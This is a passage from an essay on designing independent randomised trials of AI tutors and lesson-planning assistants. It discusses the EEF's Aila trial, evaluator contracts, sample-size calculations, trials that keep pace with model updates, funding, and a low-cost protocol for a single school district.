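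The EEF also published the results least favorable to Oak. According to *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers used Aila for only about 7 percent of their lessons in an average week, and for fewer as the weeks went on. Many preferred other AI tools. Fewer than one in five thought Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

The low usage makes the 24 percent saving harder to explain. If every lesson took equally long to plan, cutting the planning time for 7 percent of lessons to zero would save only 7 percent. To save 24 percent, those lessons would normally have to take about three and a half times as long to plan as the average lesson, and Aila would have to eliminate all of that time. Teachers may well have kept Aila for the lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take longest. But they knew which group they were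 in and reported their own hours, so some of the saving could come from how they filled in the diaries. The EEF gave the finding a "high" security rating, which looks generous to me on this point.

The EEF also reports two different numbers of schools, 108 in its press release and 86 on its project page. It may be that 108 joined and 86 finished, but if 22 schools left, readers need to know which trial group they were in. The trial was less independent of the government than of Oak, since public money pays for Oak and endowed the EEF.

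### Choosing the evaluator and writing the contract

A tutoring trial should be funded by an organization with no stake in the result, such as a foundation, a government or a group of school districts. The funder should invite bids from evaluators and choose one itself. If the vendor chooses, evaluators who want more work have a reason to go easy on the product, even if nobody asks them to.

The vendor still has to cooperate, because it runs the software and usually holds the logs. Its promises should go into a contract before anyone assigns students to groups.

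| Subject | What the contract should require | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator publishes whatever the result. The vendor has 30 days to point out factual errors but no veto. | A disappointing trial disappearing |
| Withdrawal | If the vendor pulls out, the evaluator reports when and publishes what it has. | A vendor leaving once early results look bad |
| Test scores | Schools send them straight to the evaluator. | The vendor seeing scores before it settles the analysis |
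| Usage logs | The vendor sends weekly logs for every assigned student, including those who never log on. | A new definition of "use" after the scores are in |
| Support | Trial schools get the same training and help as paying customers. | A result that ordinary schools can't repeat |
| Fees | The evaluator's fee is the same whatever the result, and it takes no other work from the vendor for two years. | An evaluator hoping for future business |
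| Advertising | The vendor quotes the main result and its interval whenever it cites the trial. | Publicity based on the best subgroup |

Some vendors will refuse to sign. The evaluator can then buy ordinary licences or use a free version, as the World Bank seems to have done with Copilot in Nigeria. It would probably not get the usage logs, and would need to check that the terms of service allow the study.

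### From the draw to the report

The evaluator should register the trial and its full analysis plan before the first lesson, since a plan filed after the scores arrive proves little. IGL (2026), a group that helps governments run experiments, offers a template for what to fix in advance, including who can take part, how the researchers assign them, how they will calculate the effect of assignment, and the assumptions behind the sample size. The evaluator also uses the template to describe the programme in enough detail for someone else to replicate it exactly.

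Trials of AI tutors are hard to replicate exactly because the product can change overnight. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, a public record on the UK government's website, names GPT-4o as the model "currently" behind Aila. That is more than many vendors disclose, but a trial also needs a dated log of each change to the model, its instructions, the interface and the default settings. The vendor should keep this log and a copy of the instructions. If the model changes in week five, readers can then see that the result covers two versions.

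The evaluator should fix the list of students before randomly assigning them, and should do the assignment itself. If students work alone with the tutor in supervised sessions, the evaluator can assign them individually. If the teacher builds lessons around the tutor, the evaluator has to assign whole classes, which takes far more students.

With three groups, an evaluator could answer the questions most schools have. One group uses the tutor, the second spends the same time on the same product with the AI switched off, and the third has ordinary lessons. If there is money for only two groups, the evaluator should usually drop the one with ordinary lessons, because most schools already have practice software.

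All the students should take an independent test without AI at the end of the programme and another about three months later. The markers shouldn't know which students had the tutor. The second test is easy to cut when money runs short, so the budget should include money reserved for it.

The contract should also set a date for the report, perhaps six months after the final test. To meet that deadline, the evaluator can write the analysis code before the scores arrive and test it on invented data. The report should include every figure listed in the What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Reporting Guide for Study Authors*, such as how many classes and students each group lost. The evaluator should publish the code on the same day as the report. It can also share anonymous data or, if students would be too easy to identify, let other researchers analyse the data in a secure system.

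### How many classrooms it takes

The most expensive decision is the size of the trial. For a trial that assigns half of its classrooms to the tutor, the standard formula is:

Minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(4 ÷ J) × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)]

Here J is the total number of classrooms, n is the number of students in each, and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classrooms. The 2.8 adds 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of passing it.

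Fab AI planned the Sierra Leone trial with 48 classrooms of 30 students and assumed that 7 percent of the variation lay between classrooms.

1. Work out the part in the inner brackets: 0.07 + (0.93 ÷ 30) = 0.101.
2. Multiply it by 4 ÷ 48, which gives 0.0084.
3. Take the square root, which is 0.092.
4. Multiply by 2.8, which gives 0.257 SD, the figure in the registration.

Adding students to each classroom helps little. With 60 students in each of the 48 classrooms, the minimum detectable effect falls only to 0.24 SD, and even with unlimited students it would be 0.21 SD. Doubling the number of classrooms to 96 instead lowers it to 0.18 SD.

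Rearranging the formula gives the number of classrooms needed to detect a chosen effect. The last column assumes that earlier test scores explain half of the variation, both between and within classrooms. Adjusting for those scores then halves the number of classrooms the trial needs.

| Effect to detect | Classrooms of 30 | Students | Classrooms if earlier scores explain half |
|---|---|---|---|
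| 0.20 SD | About 80 | 2,400 | About 40 |
| 0.10 SD | About 320 | 9,600 | About 160 |
| 0.06 SD | About 880 | 26,400 | About 440 |
| 0.05 SD | About 1,270 | 38,000 | About 630 |

The average effect in large education trials is 0.06 SD, so a trial with 48 classrooms would fail to detect most effects of ordinary size. The last row matters too, because adding AI to decent practice software could easily improve learning by as little as 0.05 SD.

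Halving the sample requires an earlier test that predicts final scores well. In Sierra Leone, students who started 1 SD ahead finished only 0.27 SD ahead, so starting scores explained roughly 7 percent of the variation in final scores. Fab AI described its estimate that 7 percent of the variation lies between classrooms as "conditional", so that estimate may already adjust for some differences in starting scores or between schools. If it does, halving the sample would count part of that adjustment twice.

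A trial can also end up too small if its planners underestimate the variation between classrooms. The standard error in the finished trial was 0.115, which matches the formula if about 13 percent of the variation lies between classrooms. At 13 percent, detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 500 classrooms instead of 320. Planners should therefore try several values, and use results from similar schools if they can.

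Assigning students individually, rather than by class or school, greatly reduces the number a trial needs. Such a trial needs about 3,100 students to detect an effect of 0.10 SD without using earlier scores, or about 1,600 if earlier scores explain half the variation in outcomes. However, students who have the tutor may share it or its answers with classmates in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small.

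Large trials are feasible. Morton and Smith describe one with 240 schools and 6,168 students. A trial of that size can detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations (SD) if a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools and earlier scores explain half. The EEF's homework trial of Gemini will have at most 51 schools. On the same assumptions, with 100 students in each school and whole schools assigned together, it could detect only an effect of about 0.18 SD or more. That is a large effect to expect from six weeks of homework, so if the trial finds no significant effect, schools shouldn't conclude that the tutor doesn't work.

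### Trials that keep up with the product

The main objection to such a trial is that the vendor may replace the model twice in the time it takes an evaluator to recruit 320 classrooms, run the trial for a year and publish the results. This objection is partly right, and there are three ways to respond to it.

One option is to run shorter trials. Google and Fab AI's lessons took eight weeks, and Ghahramani announced a playbook to help others run similar studies quickly. But the results came out almost nine months after registration and six months after the final test. The Aila trial was slower, with ten weeks of use and results published about ten months after it ended. Faster analysis would therefore save more time than fewer weeks of lessons. An evaluator with the analysis code ready and a multiple-choice test could publish the main result within a month and the full report later.

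An eight-week trial may be too short for a modest benefit to show up or for the novelty to wear off. Trials this short are better for testing a vendor's claim of quick gains than for helping a school decide on a three-year contract.

Another response is to repeat the same trial every term. Suppose an evaluator recruits 80 new classrooms each term and keeps the protocol, the comparison and the difficulty of the test the same, while the vendor updates the tutor as it likes. The smallest effect that one term's trial can detect is 0.20 SD. Pooling the 320 classrooms from four terms lowers that minimum to 0.10 SD for the average effect across versions. Detecting whether the tutor has improved is much harder, since the results of two terms would have to differ by about 0.28 SD. The evaluator publishes every term's result, so the vendor can't pick the best one.

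Google's promised series of trials is better than a single trial, but Google is a partner in it. The trials registered so far also differ in country and subject, so a buyer couldn't tell whether a better result came from a better model or from different students.

The fastest option is for outside researchers to run a trial comparing old and new versions of the tutor on the vendor's live platform. The vendor would have to give up control over who gets which version and the right to block publication. Otherwise, the trial would be no more independent than the vendor's usual product testing. Testing whether either version is better than no tutor would still require some schools to go without the tutor at first.

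A model update also leaves some of a trial's findings intact, such as whether teachers can fit the sessions in.

### Cost and who should pay

The average EEF trial costs about £500,000, according to Sims and colleagues. The Aila trial had a grant of £433,589, or about £930 per teacher. The EEF has set aside £2.5 million for research on how generative AI affects learning, enough for about five trials at the average cost.

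Vendors profit from good evidence, so it seems fair for them to pay for it, but an evaluator paid by one vendor isn't independent of it. If many vendors paid a fee into a common fund, and a foundation chose the products and the evaluators, no single vendor could expect anything in return. Vendors as a group would still have some influence, though, and those with weak products would have little reason to join.

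Buyers have a better reason to pay, since they lose money and lesson time if a product fails. Suppose 100 districts each buy 10,000 licences at $15 a year. Five percent of their combined $15 million spending would be $750,000, enough for a trial of about the EEF's average size. No district would pay for such a trial alone, because every other district could read the results for free. A state or national government can solve that problem by funding the trial for all of them, which is a good argument for rebuilding the institute that the United States has just cut.

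Once thousands of schools use a tutor, a cheaper study may be good enough. Sims and colleagues recommend using test records that governments already hold to compare schools that adopted a programme with similar schools that didn't. When researchers checked such comparisons against randomised trials in England, the typical bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 SD, though 0.03 SD is half of a typical effect. The method also works only when schools choose the programme. If students choose how much to use it, the comparison has the same problem as the vendors' claims about heavy users.

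### A minimum version for one district

A district that plans to buy a tutor anyway can run a useful trial for little more than staff time.

1. Buy licences for half of the eligible students for one term, and promise the other half licences for the next term.
2. Before the draw, post a one-page plan on a public registry. It should name the students, the test and the main calculation.
3. Draw lots within each school. Putting all the tutored students in one school would make the result useless.
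4. Use a test that the district already gives, and make sure students take it without AI.
5. Ask a local university or another district's research office to analyse the scores. The person who chose the product shouldn't do it.
6. Count every student in the draw, including those who never logged on.
7. Within three months, publish each group's average, SD, number of students and minutes of use.

If the district assigned 1,000 students individually, and earlier scores explained half the variation, the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.13 SD. If it instead assigned 40 whole classes of 25, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.20 SD. A single district will therefore often get an unclear answer about learning, although it will get a clear one about use.

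The plan could detect much smaller effects if other districts copied it. Ten districts with 40 classrooms each could together detect an effect of about 0.06 SD if they used the same comparison and tests that measure much the same thing. They should agree to pool their results before any of them sees its own, or the districts with disappointing results may quietly drop out.
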